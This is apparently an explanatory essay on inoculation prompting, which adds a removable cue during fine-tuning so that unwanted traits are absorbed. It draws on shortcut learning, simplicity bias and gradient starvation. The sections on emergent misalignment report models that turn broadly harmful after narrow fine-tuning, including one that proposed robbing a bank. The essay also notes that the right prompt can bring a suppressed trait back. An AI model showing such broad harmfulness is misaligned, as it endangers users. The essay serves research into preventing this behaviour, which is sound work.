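# Supplying shortcuts on purpose to absorb unwanted learning during fine-tuning

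## The idea and the concepts it rests on

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a new skill or manner. The examples often contain unwanted traits as well as the intended ones, and the model learns both. A family of methods from 2025 and 2026 addresses this by adding something during training, such as an instruction, that already accounts for the unwanted traits. The trainer removes the addition after training and hopes that the unwanted traits go with it.

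In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately silly example that makes the parts of the idea easy to see. They took GSM8K, a set of short arithmetic problems with worked solutions, and had GPT-4o rewrite every solution in Spanish and in capital letters, leaving the questions in English. A judge model then scored the arithmetic for correctness, and they discarded any answer that scored below 90 out of 100. In one record, a user asks how many clips Natalia sold in April and May, and the reply begins "NATALIA VENDIÓ".

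Suppose the trainer wants the capitals and not the Spanish. A model fine-tuned on these records learns both habits and shows them even on questions unrelated to arithmetic. Tan and colleagues add the line "You always speak in Spanish." to the start of each record and leave the questions and answers unchanged. After fine-tuning on these records, they remove the line, ask the model 100 general chat questions, and have a judge score the answers separately for Spanish and for capitals. They also run the reverse experiment, in which Spanish is the wanted habit and the added line is about capitals, in case one habit is harder to learn than the other.

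In this example, the capitals are the wanted trait, the Spanish is the unwanted trait, and the added line is the supplied cue. The trainer hopes for absorption, in which the cue accounts for the Spanish, so the rest of the model learns less of it. Leakage is Spanish that appears after training under prompts that do not ask for it, and some occurs in practice. The cue can be an instruction, an arbitrary token, a vector added to the model's internal activations, or a small block of extra weights.

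### What fine-tuning changes

The line about Spanish is in the system prompt, the text a developer puts before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The usual default is "You are a helpful assistant."

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how poorly those probabilities match the training answer. Its usual form is cross-entropy:

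L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | s, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for the system prompt, x for the question and yₜ for the t-th token of the answer. The sum runs over the answer's tokens alone. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) train this way in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, masking the system prompt and the user's turn out of the loss. The model is therefore trained to produce the answer given the line about Spanish, but not to produce the line itself.

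The gradient measures how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight. Training moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes the gradient again on new examples, and repeats this for thousands of steps. An example the model already predicts well has a small loss and a small gradient, so it changes the weights very little.

The whole method leans on that last fact, and a little algebra shows how. The text of an answer fixes both its language and its case, so the loss on a record splits exactly into parts:

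−log p(y | s, x) = −log p(Spanish | s, x) − log p(capitals | Spanish, s, x) − log p(y | Spanish, capitals, s, x)

Suppose, for illustration, that the model would answer an English question in Spanish one time in a hundred when given no special instruction. The Spanish term is then −log 0.01, or about 4.6. If adding "You always speak in Spanish" before the question raises the probability to 0.95, the term falls to about 0.05. The size of its gradient with respect to the log-odds of answering in Spanish is 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The capitals term hardly changes, because the added line doesn't mention capitals. So, at least at the first step, nearly all the training pressure falls on the trait the trainer wants. This calculation doesn't cover later steps, and because the terms share one set of weights, an update made for the capitals can still shift the language.

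Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. They freeze the original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + cBA, where c is a scaling factor. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. Domingues and colleagues use r = 32, which gives a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adapters are also easy to add and remove, and in *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) make use of this by using one as the cue. They train an adapter on the unwanted trait alone, keep it frozen while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard the first.

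### Shortcuts, and a fault put to use

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right output on the training data but not in general. It relies on a spurious correlation, a statistical link in the training data that does not hold where the model will be used. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines spurious correlations more formally. In a task that maps input features to a target, the relevant features are those that should determine the target. Any correlation between the target and the remaining features is spurious, even if it is perfect. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on what the trainer wants the model to learn. If someone wanted to sort birds by habitat, the relevant feature would be the water behind the duck, not the duck itself. The same is true of the Spanish records, since nothing in them shows that the trainer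 wants the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish.

The standard example from images is the cow on the beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial recognition service, which labelled a cow in an alpine pasture correctly with 99 per cent confidence. For a cow by the sea, its top labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. A few photographs are weak evidence, but the paper also measured the effect with images from wildlife cameras. A classifier trained on some camera sites made errors on 19 per cent of images from those sites and 41 per cent from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these error rates to 8 and 20 per cent. A gap remained, so the scenery probably doesn't explain all of it.

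*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied shortcuts in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. In the standard training set, this shortcut agreed with the correct label in 2,158 cases and disagreed in 261. McCoy and colleagues then wrote sentence pairs on which it fails, such as "The actor was paid by the judge" followed by "The actor paid the judge". All four models they tested had scored well on the ordinary test, but on most of the new cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer they scored below 10 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. Current systems still learn such shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents that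 learn to call a tool because of an incidental cue in the request.

Most work on shortcut learning treats it as a defect. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) take it as clear that "shortcut learning is to be avoided", and later research has mostly looked for ways to detect or remove shortcuts. A model that relies on grass to recognise cows learns less about the cows themselves, which is a problem if the trainer wants it to learn about cows. The same effect is useful if the model would otherwise learn an unwanted trait, and the trainer supplies the cue and controls when it is present. Geirhos and colleagues mention a parallel from animal learning, the blocking effect, in which an animal that already associates a flash of light with food sometimes fails to associate a new, equally reliable signal with the food.

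People have planted shortcuts before. The 2024 survey lists data poisoning by attackers, watermarks that identify a model's owner, and test datasets built to expose models' weaknesses. The shortcuts in the first two are meant to stay in the model, whereas the ones described here are meant to absorb unwanted learning and then be removed.

Calling the line about Spanish a shortcut is somewhat awkward. Grass can correlate with the label because it appears in some photographs and not in others, but the line precedes every record, so it cannot correlate with anything in the data. It predicts Spanish only because requests for Spanish went together with Spanish in the model's earlier training. The line also competes with something different. Grass competes with the shape of the cow, another feature of the same picture, whereas the line competes with a change in the model's defaults that would make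 it answer everyone in Spanish, whatever the prompt. How much of the older theory still applies is an open question that the analogy alone does not answer.

### Why not clean the data?

Because filtering removes whole records, a trainer who knows that the Spanish is unwanted can filter it out only if some records show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. Such clean examples sometimes exist. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) kept only positive restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and negative ones that do not, so that mentioning ambiance predicted a good review. It also set aside 4,279 reviews that break this pattern, and a trainer could put some of them back to undo the damage. McCoy and colleagues similarly added sentence pairs on which the word-matching trick fails, and found that this made the fault less severe.

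Filtering won't work on the Spanish records because every answer in capitals is also in Spanish, so removing the Spanish would remove the whole dataset. Tan and colleagues have a second dataset for contrast, with half its answers in Spanish and half in French, where a filter would remove the Spanish in one pass.

Rewriting the answers is better than filtering them, and in this toy case the plainly sensible choice is to have a model translate them into English and keep the capitals. But rewriting requires someone to identify exactly what is wrong with each answer and produce a version without the fault. Riché and colleagues are concerned with training on tasks that people struggle to oversee, where a trainer may suspect a bad habit in the data but be unable to remove it line by line.

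In many of the experiments, the unwanted trait is even harder to remove because the training examples do not display it. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Domingues and colleagues count it only when the question and the harmful content both lie outside the subject of the training data and the model has not merely become less competent. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training GPT-4o on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with wrong advice in fields from health to car maintenance. Their model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues point to a "toxic persona" feature inside the model, while Li, Dai and colleagues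 (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, find the effect strongest on prompts that the original model already represents as close to the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an effect so brittle that the length of the training answers alone could determine how quickly it seemed to wear off.

### What absorption needs

Three things have to be true for a supplied cue to do its work.

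The cue has to fit the unwanted part of the data. In the running example, adding the line must make Spanish answers likely before any fine-tuning. How strongly a cue does this is called its elicitation strength, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found it a useful guide to how well an instruction will work. An instruction cannot meet the condition if the model refuses it or is unable to do what it asks. Riché and colleagues give the example of an invented letter-shifting cipher, which a model that has never learned it cannot produce on request. A cue can also fit too much of the data. "Answer in Spanish capitals" would match the records better than the line about Spanish does, but it would leave the model almost nothing to learn.

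Fitting the data through the cue must also be easier than making a general change to the model. Either route can lower the loss, and the loss alone does not determine which one training takes. If a frozen adapter already produces the trait, no further change is needed. An instruction to speak Spanish requires little further change if the model follows it reliably. If the model follows it only seven times in ten, training can remove the remaining loss by making the model follow the instruction more strictly or by making it speak Spanish everywhere. Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes the data less surprising and so reduces the pressure for a global update. Riché and colleagues observe a lower starting loss with their adapter attached, which is consistent with this. The lower starting loss shows that less remains to be learned, but not which route training takes for the rest,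 and "easier" remains imprecise until someone defines how to measure it.

Finally, removing the cue must not also remove the wanted trait. Every record with capitals also has the line about Spanish in front of it, so a model that capitalises only when the line is present fits the training data as well as one that always capitalises. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) call it conditionalization when a learned trait becomes tied to features of the training context like this. An irrelevant line can cause it as well as a relevant one.

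The absence of the unwanted trait proves little on its own, since setting the learning rate to zero would also prevent it, as Riché and colleagues remark. They also object to experiments in which the wanted trait is a narrow bad habit, such as giving bad medical advice, and the unwanted trait is the broad misalignment that results from it. In such experiments, any method that hampers generalisation overall will look successful. Their own experiments pair traits that would both generalise without intervention, such as answering in French and emergent misalignment, and test whether a method can suppress one while allowing the other to generalise. Even if a method can do this, removing the cue from the input leaves the trained weights unchanged, and *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the right prompt can still bring the unwanted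 trait back.

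## Which cue a network picks when several would do

Absorption works only if fitting the data through the cue is easier than changing the model in general, so "easier" needs a definition. Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that fits the data, offers several definitions. In most of the experiments, researchers build a dataset in which two or more features each predict the right answer, train a network on it, and then test the network on examples where the features disagree.

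### One easy feature against 249 hard ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by counting how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs if it uses that feature alone. Each feature is a single number. For a linear feature, the positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and the negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one cut separates them. For a 5-slab feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Each example in their main dataset has 50 features, one linear and 49 slab, and any one of them predicts the label perfectly.

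To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues scrambled one group of features at a time. They replaced the linear feature of each test example with that of another example drawn at random, which preserves the overall spread of values but breaks the link with the label. The network could then tell positives from negatives no better than chance. When they scrambled all the slab features, performance stayed perfect and even the raw outputs hardly changed. The result was the same with 249 slab features and a single linear one. The networks could have learned the slabs, because they reached 100 per cent accuracy when trained on the same number of examples with the linear feature deleted.

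They then limited the linear feature to at most 95 per cent accuracy, while every slab feature (now with seven bands) remained perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and scored about 95 per cent. This is encouraging for supplied cues because an instruction rarely fits every record, and here an imperfect cue was enough to keep the networks from learning many perfect ones.

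Some theory supports these results. Shah and colleagues prove, for a network with one hidden layer and data with one linear and one 3-slab feature, that training makes the weights on the linear feature large while those on the slab feature barely move. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) extends the proof to data that no single straight cut can separate, and shows for one family of such data that the bias toward simple features grows stronger late in training. But these networks all start from random weights, and a slab feature is much harder to learn than a linear one. In fine-tuning, the unwanted traits in the data are often things the language model already does well.

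### Colour before size, size before shape

Researchers can count straight pieces for features invented for the purpose, but not for colour or politeness. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) uses pictures of simple objects that vary in colour, size, shape and orientation. In the training pictures, each class has its own colour, size, shape and orientation, so any of the four gives the label. The test pictures mix features from different classes.

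The networks relied almost entirely on colour. Two of the three types, a plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer, were only a third accurate on each of the other cues, which is chance level with three classes. The third type, a residual network, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. Repeating the training from ten random starts gave the same ranking, and when the researchers took colour out of the comparison, size became the dominant cue. In the same test on photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these three explained all of the networks' accuracy, so the networks were probably also using a cue that nobody had labelled. A trainer who supplies a cue may likewise not know all the alternatives available to the network.

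Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No general method can compute it, so as a stand-in they use the parameter count of the smallest residual network that can memorise the labels from one cue with less than 1 per cent error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were too few. Networks adopt the cues in the same order.

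The link between complexity and preference runs through the space of possible weights. Earlier theoretical work gives an upper bound on the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function f, where K(f) is the complexity of f and a and b are constants:

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Simple functions can therefore take up a far larger share of the space than complex ones, and training is more likely to end at one of them. To check this, Scimeca and colleagues took networks that already relied on a given cue, disturbed their weights, and trained them again on the ambiguous data. Networks that had relied on colour returned to colour even after large disturbances. Networks that had relied on shape or orientation kept their cue after small disturbances but moved to colour after larger ones.

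The disturbed networks are the closest parallel here to fine-tuning, which also starts from weights set by earlier training. They suggest that training can reach a solution close to the starting weights even when a simpler one exists further away. If so, how much of the whole weight space a solution occupies matters less for a pretrained model than which solutions are near its starting weights.

### Availability

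A network can also pick a feature because it is prominent. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that earlier work often conflated: predictivity, which is how often a feature agrees with the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They generate data from two hidden numbers, a core feature that predicts the label correctly 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that does so at most that often. They make the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. They then compare the network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible statistical classifier, and count only the excess as bias.

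When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With the shortcut amplified 64 times, they over-relied on it even though it was right only 85 per cent of the time. Deeper networks showed more of this bias, and linear ones very little. Hermann and colleagues also derive this difference mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, under some simplifying approximations. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both helped predict the class, making one object larger led the network to rely more on that object.

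*Sometimes less is more* (2026), which uses the same two definitions, acknowledges that availability is much harder to define uniquely than the number of straight pieces. One practical measure is how easily a feature can be decoded from the network before training starts. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that networks favour the feature that is easiest to decode at that point. A trainer can also measure elicitation strength, which Wichers and colleagues use to choose instructions, before training, but this measure uses the model's outputs rather than its internal activations.

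### The price of a rule

None of these measures takes account of how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, bring it in by treating learning as a problem of sending a message. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of N examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can first describe a rule p for predicting labels from inputs, and then send whatever the receiver needs to correct the rule's predictions. The total cost in bits is

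J(p) = L(p) + Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where L(p) is the cost of describing the rule and the sum is the cost of describing the data, given the rule. The sender pays for the rule once but for the corrections on every example. If rule A is cheap but fits poorly, rule B is expensive but fits well, and D is the average correction cost per example, the two break even at

N* = (L(B) − L(A)) / (D(A) − D(B))

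With fewer than N* examples the cheap rule gives the shorter message, and with more the expensive one does.

Marty and colleagues estimate L for a real network by training it on larger and larger portions of the data and adding up the extra loss on new examples along the way. In effect, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They tested this on networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was in the lower or upper half of the range, where the digit's colour was also a clue to the answer. With little data the networks used colour, and with more they switched to the digit's shape. In a second version, each image also had a small watermark from a bank of patterns that the networks could only memorise, and with enough data they switched from shape to the watermarks. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although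 the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden jump.

Applied to the Spanish records, the formula implies that a weak cue should do worse as the dataset grows, while a nearly perfect one should hold up. A capable model needs almost no bits to learn to follow the instruction to speak Spanish, but it needs more, say 200 (an invented figure), to learn to speak Spanish by default. If the model follows the instruction seven times in ten, each record leaves −log₂ 0.7, or about 0.51 bits, unexplained, so the new default saves more bits than it adds after roughly 390 records. At 95 per cent, this takes about 2,700 records, and at 99 per cent nearly 14,000. The calculation ignores the possibility that training makes the model follow the instruction more strictly, which may take fewer bits than either alternative. It also extends a theory that Marty and colleagues tested on networks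 with random starting weights, so it is only a prediction to test.

For the capitals, by contrast, "always use capitals" and "use capitals when the line about Spanish is present" both fit every record, so D is the same for both rules and N* doesn't exist. More records of the same kind can't separate the rules, and the choice depends only on how complex each rule is. A trainer therefore can't expect to cure conditionalization by collecting more data unless some of the new records lack the line.

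Marty and colleagues also remark that a pretrained model has already learned a good deal of structure, which makes complex rules easier to learn in fine-tuning. This matters more here than their main result. Spanish, for example, is very complicated to learn from scratch but takes little further learning for a model that already speaks it.

### What is simple for a language model

For a pretrained model, "simple" has to mean simple given what the model already knows. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 models on prompts containing a few labelled examples, chosen so that two features explained the labels equally well. The models strongly favoured sentiment over punctuation, although looking for a punctuation mark is surely the simpler rule by a count of straight pieces or of parameters. An instruction could shift a preference,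 but not always a strong one. That experiment changed no weights, but *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports something similar for fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, on sentences that it could sort either by a grammatical property or by whether "the" came before "a". They concluded that pretraining can teach a preference for the grammatical property, but only with abundant data.

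*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises a more general result from Lovering and colleagues (2021), that a feature's extractability after pretraining and the amount of evidence for it in the fine-tuning data predict how much it influences the fine-tuned model. The 2023 paper finds a bias towards extractable features in reinforcement learning too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) adds that the bias persists even when a network has learned the hard feature well. When researchers trained new classifiers on top of networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature, and both were highly predictive, the classifiers strongly favoured the easy one.

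*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a thesis on fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, shows that inserting a single date into each training example of one class can create a shortcut in a language model. In one experiment, a model learned to classify film reviews after a date was added to every review of one class. When all 25,000 test reviews contained a date, the model put 24,686 of them in the class that the dates had marked. A model fine-tuned without dates split them 14,003 to 10,997. The effect persisted when the inserted dates varied from review to review, so it doesn't depend on one particular string.

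The adapter's rank had a less consistent effect, and the thesis gives no dependable rule for setting it. With one inserted token per affected review, a higher rank widened the gap between accuracy on reviews with the token and on clean ones. With heavy insertion, where the added tokens equaled a tenth of the review's length, a higher rank narrowed the gap, from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64 in the smallest model. Mateos Salles suggests that the inserted token corresponds to roughly one direction in the model's activations, which even a rank-1 adapter can capture, and that extra rank helps with the meaning of the text only when the token leaves something unexplained. Both patterns had exceptions. With light insertion of dates in a larger model, the gap shrank slightly as rank rose, from 4.2 to 3.6 points. With heavy insertion on a set of common-sense questions, it grew from 4.6 to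 8.8 points in one model.

A cue evidently needn't mean anything to become a shortcut, since an arbitrary date has no connection with whether a film is good. *Spurious Tool Use*, however, suggests that a cue's meaning does matter. It trained agents by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems. When a tag resembling a web-index marker preceded the factual questions, the same tag later raised needless searches on mathematics problems by as much as 39.2 percentage points. Tags in the same position that looked like computer code raised them by at most 3.5 points. The evidence is thin, with one training run per condition, and one of the successful cues was an instruction about answer formatting, which is only loosely related to searching.

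The two results are compatible if a model can learn an association with an arbitrary token but needs some training to do so. This delay does no harm in the thesis, but it does with a supplied cue, because the model is also learning the unwanted trait in general while the association is still forming. A cue that already produces the trait avoids this early period. The agents in *Spurious Tool Use* also formed no shortcut for a tool they hadn't learned to use well, which fits the earlier point that a cue cannot trigger a behaviour the model lacks.

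### When the broad change is the cheap one

In emergent misalignment, the supplied cue competes with a broad change in the model's behaviour. If a model can fit a set of bad medical answers more easily by becoming harmful in general than by learning to give bad advice only about medicine, training will tend to make it harmful in general. To prevent this, the cue has to be even easier to learn.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained on one narrow dataset under different learning schedules to look for a solution that fitted the data equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They found no strong example. This is weak evidence that no such solution exists, since they searched on one dataset and may have missed it. They could also use the original model's activations on particular questions to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned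 model's answers would be, so much of the pattern seems to be in place before fine-tuning begins.

The broad change is also small by one measure, since rank-1 adapters can produce it, as Domingues and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work. This doesn't show that a narrow change would need a higher rank. *An Emergent Mirage* also finds only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable signature inside the model. Nobody has yet measured the broad and narrow changes on a common scale, though it is reasonable to suspect that the broad one is smaller.

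### Choosing a cue

If extractability is the right measure for a pretrained model, a supplied cue should be one the model can already act on. A plain request for the unwanted trait will usually be better than an unfamiliar token, if the model complies with the request.

The cue should also stay constant, at least in meaning. When Marty and colleagues enlarged the bank of watermarks that a network had to memorise, the watermark rule became harder to learn and the networks picked it up later. Yet in the thesis a hundred different dates still worked as a shortcut, presumably because the model already treats dates as one kind of thing. Rewording an instruction may therefore weaken the shortcut only slightly if every version asks for the same trait, although using many prompts could have other effects.

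The share of training examples that contain a cue can strongly affect how much a network relies on it. Mateos Salles fine-tuned the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on ten classes of pictures, with a distinctive patch for each class. Accuracy with and without the patch differed by at most 4 points when 75 per cent of the training pictures had it, and by 77 to 89 points, depending on the rank, when all of them did. This is probably because a network can fit the pictures without a patch only by learning what the objects look like, and it can then use what it learned on the rest. Similarly, a model can fit a Spanish record that lacks the added line only by becoming more likely to speak Spanish unprompted. A trainer who adds the line to three quarters of the records may therefore get much less than three quarters of the benefit.

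The opposite mistake is to put the cue where the trait is absent. *Spurious Tool Use* varied how often one of its cues coincided with searching. The cue raised needless searches by 21.7 points when the two always coincided, by about 12 points when they did so 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and not at all at 70 per cent. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern with textures laid over photographs. They trained simple classifiers on the outputs of fixed image models and tested them on pictures whose texture pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy was 57 per cent when the texture had matched the class only at chance level in training, 45 per cent when it had matched three times in four, and 11 per cent when it had always matched, so most of the drop came between the last two conditions.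 The networks of Shah and colleagues still relied on a cue that was wrong 5 per cent of the time. How much error a cue can have and still be learned probably depends on how hard the alternative is to learn.

Park and colleagues also tested how long the benefit of early training on pictures with uninformative textures lasts. Whole networks trained this way followed the texture on only 7 per cent of the conflicting test pictures. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on pictures whose texture revealed the class. The networks followed the texture on 83 per cent of the conflicting pictures after one pass through the data, and on all of them after 48 passes. The researchers conclude that a trainer has to keep the texture uninformative throughout training, because doing so early on is not "a one-time inoculation".

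Here texture is the cue to avoid, whereas a supplied cue is one the trainer wants the model to use. The result is therefore encouraging for trainers who add a cue during fine-tuning, because a reliable cue can take over quickly even if earlier training gave the network no reason to use it. But the protection is unlikely to last if training continues on the same kind of data without the cue. A second round of fine-tuning on the Spanish records without the added line would probably teach the model to speak Spanish by default.

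## How fitting one cue slows the learning of others

Gradient starvation occurs when a network learns some features more slowly because another feature already fits the examples. The term describes what happens to the neglected features, whereas simplicity bias concerns the feature the network comes to rely on. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, and Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined it in *Gradient Starvation*. The gradient of a very simple loss shows the basic mechanism.

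### The shared error

Suppose a model has to decide whether to show a trait, such as answering in Spanish, and every training example shows it. The model adds up a score

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where xⱼ is the size of feature j in the example and wⱼ is its weight. The probability of the trait is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z is also the log-odds of the trait. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two outcomes, is log(1 + e^(−z)). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes each weight by

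Δwⱼ = η (1 − p) xⱼ

The factor 1 − p is the error remaining on the example. All the features in the example share it, and only the size xⱼ is specific to feature j. If a cue raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the weights of all the other features change at a fiftieth of their original speed, however informative they are. A rule of this form would also produce the blocking effect in animals, because once an animal has learned the first signal, little error remains for learning about the second.

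The factor 1 − p is also one way to measure the pressure for a global update that Tan and colleagues describe in *Inoculation Prompting*.

### A worked example

Suppose every example contains two features. The unwanted feature has size 1 and represents a change in the model's defaults. The supplied cue has size k, which corresponds roughly to availability in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. Both weights start at zero.

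At each step the unwanted feature's weight grows by η(1 − p) and the cue's weight by η(1 − p)k, so the two weights always stand in the ratio 1 to k. A feature contributes its weight times its size to the score. If the unwanted feature contributes u, the cue therefore contributes k²u, and the total is z = (1 + k²)u. Rearranged, this gives

u = z / (1 + k²)

Removing the cue after training leaves only u. Suppose the trainer stops when the score reaches 4, where the model shows the trait 98 per cent of the time. With no cue, the unwanted feature contributes all 4. With a cue of size 1, the unwanted feature contributes 2, and the model still shows the trait 88 per cent of the time after the cue is removed. With a cue of size 3, the feature contributes 0.4, and the rate after removal is 60 per cent. The rate before training was 50 per cent, because zero weights give even odds.

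A strong cue also makes the score reach 4 sooner, so a trainer who fixes the number of steps in advance will train past that score. For small steps, the training time t needed to reach a score z satisfies (1 + k²)t = z + e^z − 1, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The table gives the unwanted feature's contribution under different stopping rules.

| Training stops | No cue | k = 1 | k = 3 |
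|---|---|---|---|
| when the score reaches 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| after the time a model with no cue needs to reach 4 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| after ten times as long | 6.3 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

So the cue slows the learning of the unwanted feature without stopping it. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so some error always remains. The unwanted feature's contribution, which is left after the cue is removed, therefore keeps growing with longer training, but very slowly. With k = 3, that contribution would reach 4 only when the total score reached 40, which would take about 400 trillion times as long as it would without the cue.

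A pretrained model doesn't start with zero weights, so a cue can already work before fine-tuning, which leaves less for training to change. In the earlier example of the Spanish records, the model answers in Spanish 1 per cent of the time by default and 95 per cent of the time with the added line. As scores, these are −4.6 and 2.9. If training continues until the probability of Spanish is 99 per cent, the score has to reach 4.6. The default has to rise by 9.2 to get there without the line, but only 1.7 remains to be gained with it. Even if that whole gain went into the default, the model would afterwards answer in Spanish only 5 per cent of the time without the line. If half did, it would do so about 2 per cent of the time. This is a rough estimate of the cue's advantage, because it assumes that the effects of the line and the default simply add up in the score, which may not hold in a real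 model.

The split also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size, so both weights here grow at about the same rate. The unwanted feature then contributes z/(1 + k), which is 1 instead of 0.4 when the score z is 4 and the cue size k is 3. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares update rules on tasks with competing features and also finds that some responses depend on the optimiser, while others occur with every rule tested.

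### Rare features and weak ones

The effect in the worked example depends on the size of a feature, but frequency has a similar effect. Tachet des Combes and colleagues consider a class in which every example contains feature A and only a fraction λ also contains feature B. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so the presence of either one is enough to identify the class. They prove that, for a network with one hidden layer and data that are easy to separate, the log-odds the network gives to an example with B alone are at most λ times those it gives to an example with A alone. If training stops when the network is 99.99 per cent confident on A alone, its confidence on B alone is at most 72 per cent when B occurs in a tenth of the class's examples, and 52 per cent when it occurs in a hundredth.

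The researchers also brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of photographs and trained a network to tell them apart. It classified every altered test picture correctly but scored 43.2 per cent on unaltered ones, slightly worse than guessing. They conclude that brightness had starved all the other features. The result shows that the network's answers depended on brightness, but the network may still have learned something else about cats and dogs, because a network can represent a feature that has little influence on its output.

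In a small demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two curved clouds of points, arranged so that the best boundary was also curved. Then they shifted the clouds slightly, so that a straight line could just pass between them. The network now used only the points' horizontal position. Training for longer didn't bring back the curved boundary, nor did several standard forms of regularisation or a switch to Adam.

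They say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the fully trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength, approximating a very wide network as a linear function of its weights. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the worked example above, because their features are independent patterns of variation across the examples, and a cue and an unwanted feature that always occur together would count as a single pattern.

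The researchers' remedy for starvation replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, so the network never becomes confident enough for the error to vanish. A trainer who supplies a cue on purpose would want the opposite effect. On handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label in training but was mostly misleading in the test, the remedy raised accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey digits. It was also tested on recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 0.85 per cent of the training pictures showed blond men. Accuracy on the group with the worst results rose from 40.35 to 83.24 per cent, while average accuracy fell by about three points. The digit result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers chose its settings with access to the test conditions.

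The network with the penalty still learned colour. When given coloured images with the digit removed, it did exactly as badly as the ordinary network. But it also learned the shapes, because the penalty left some error to learn from. A trainer who relies on absorption should therefore be wary of any penalty on confident outputs, because it would probably cause the model to learn more of the unwanted trait.

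### When the cue fits too much

In the worked example, a wanted feature of size 1 would lose the same share as an unwanted one. If "Answer in Spanish capitals" were a cue of size 3 for both traits, the capitals would also end up at 0.4 instead of 4.

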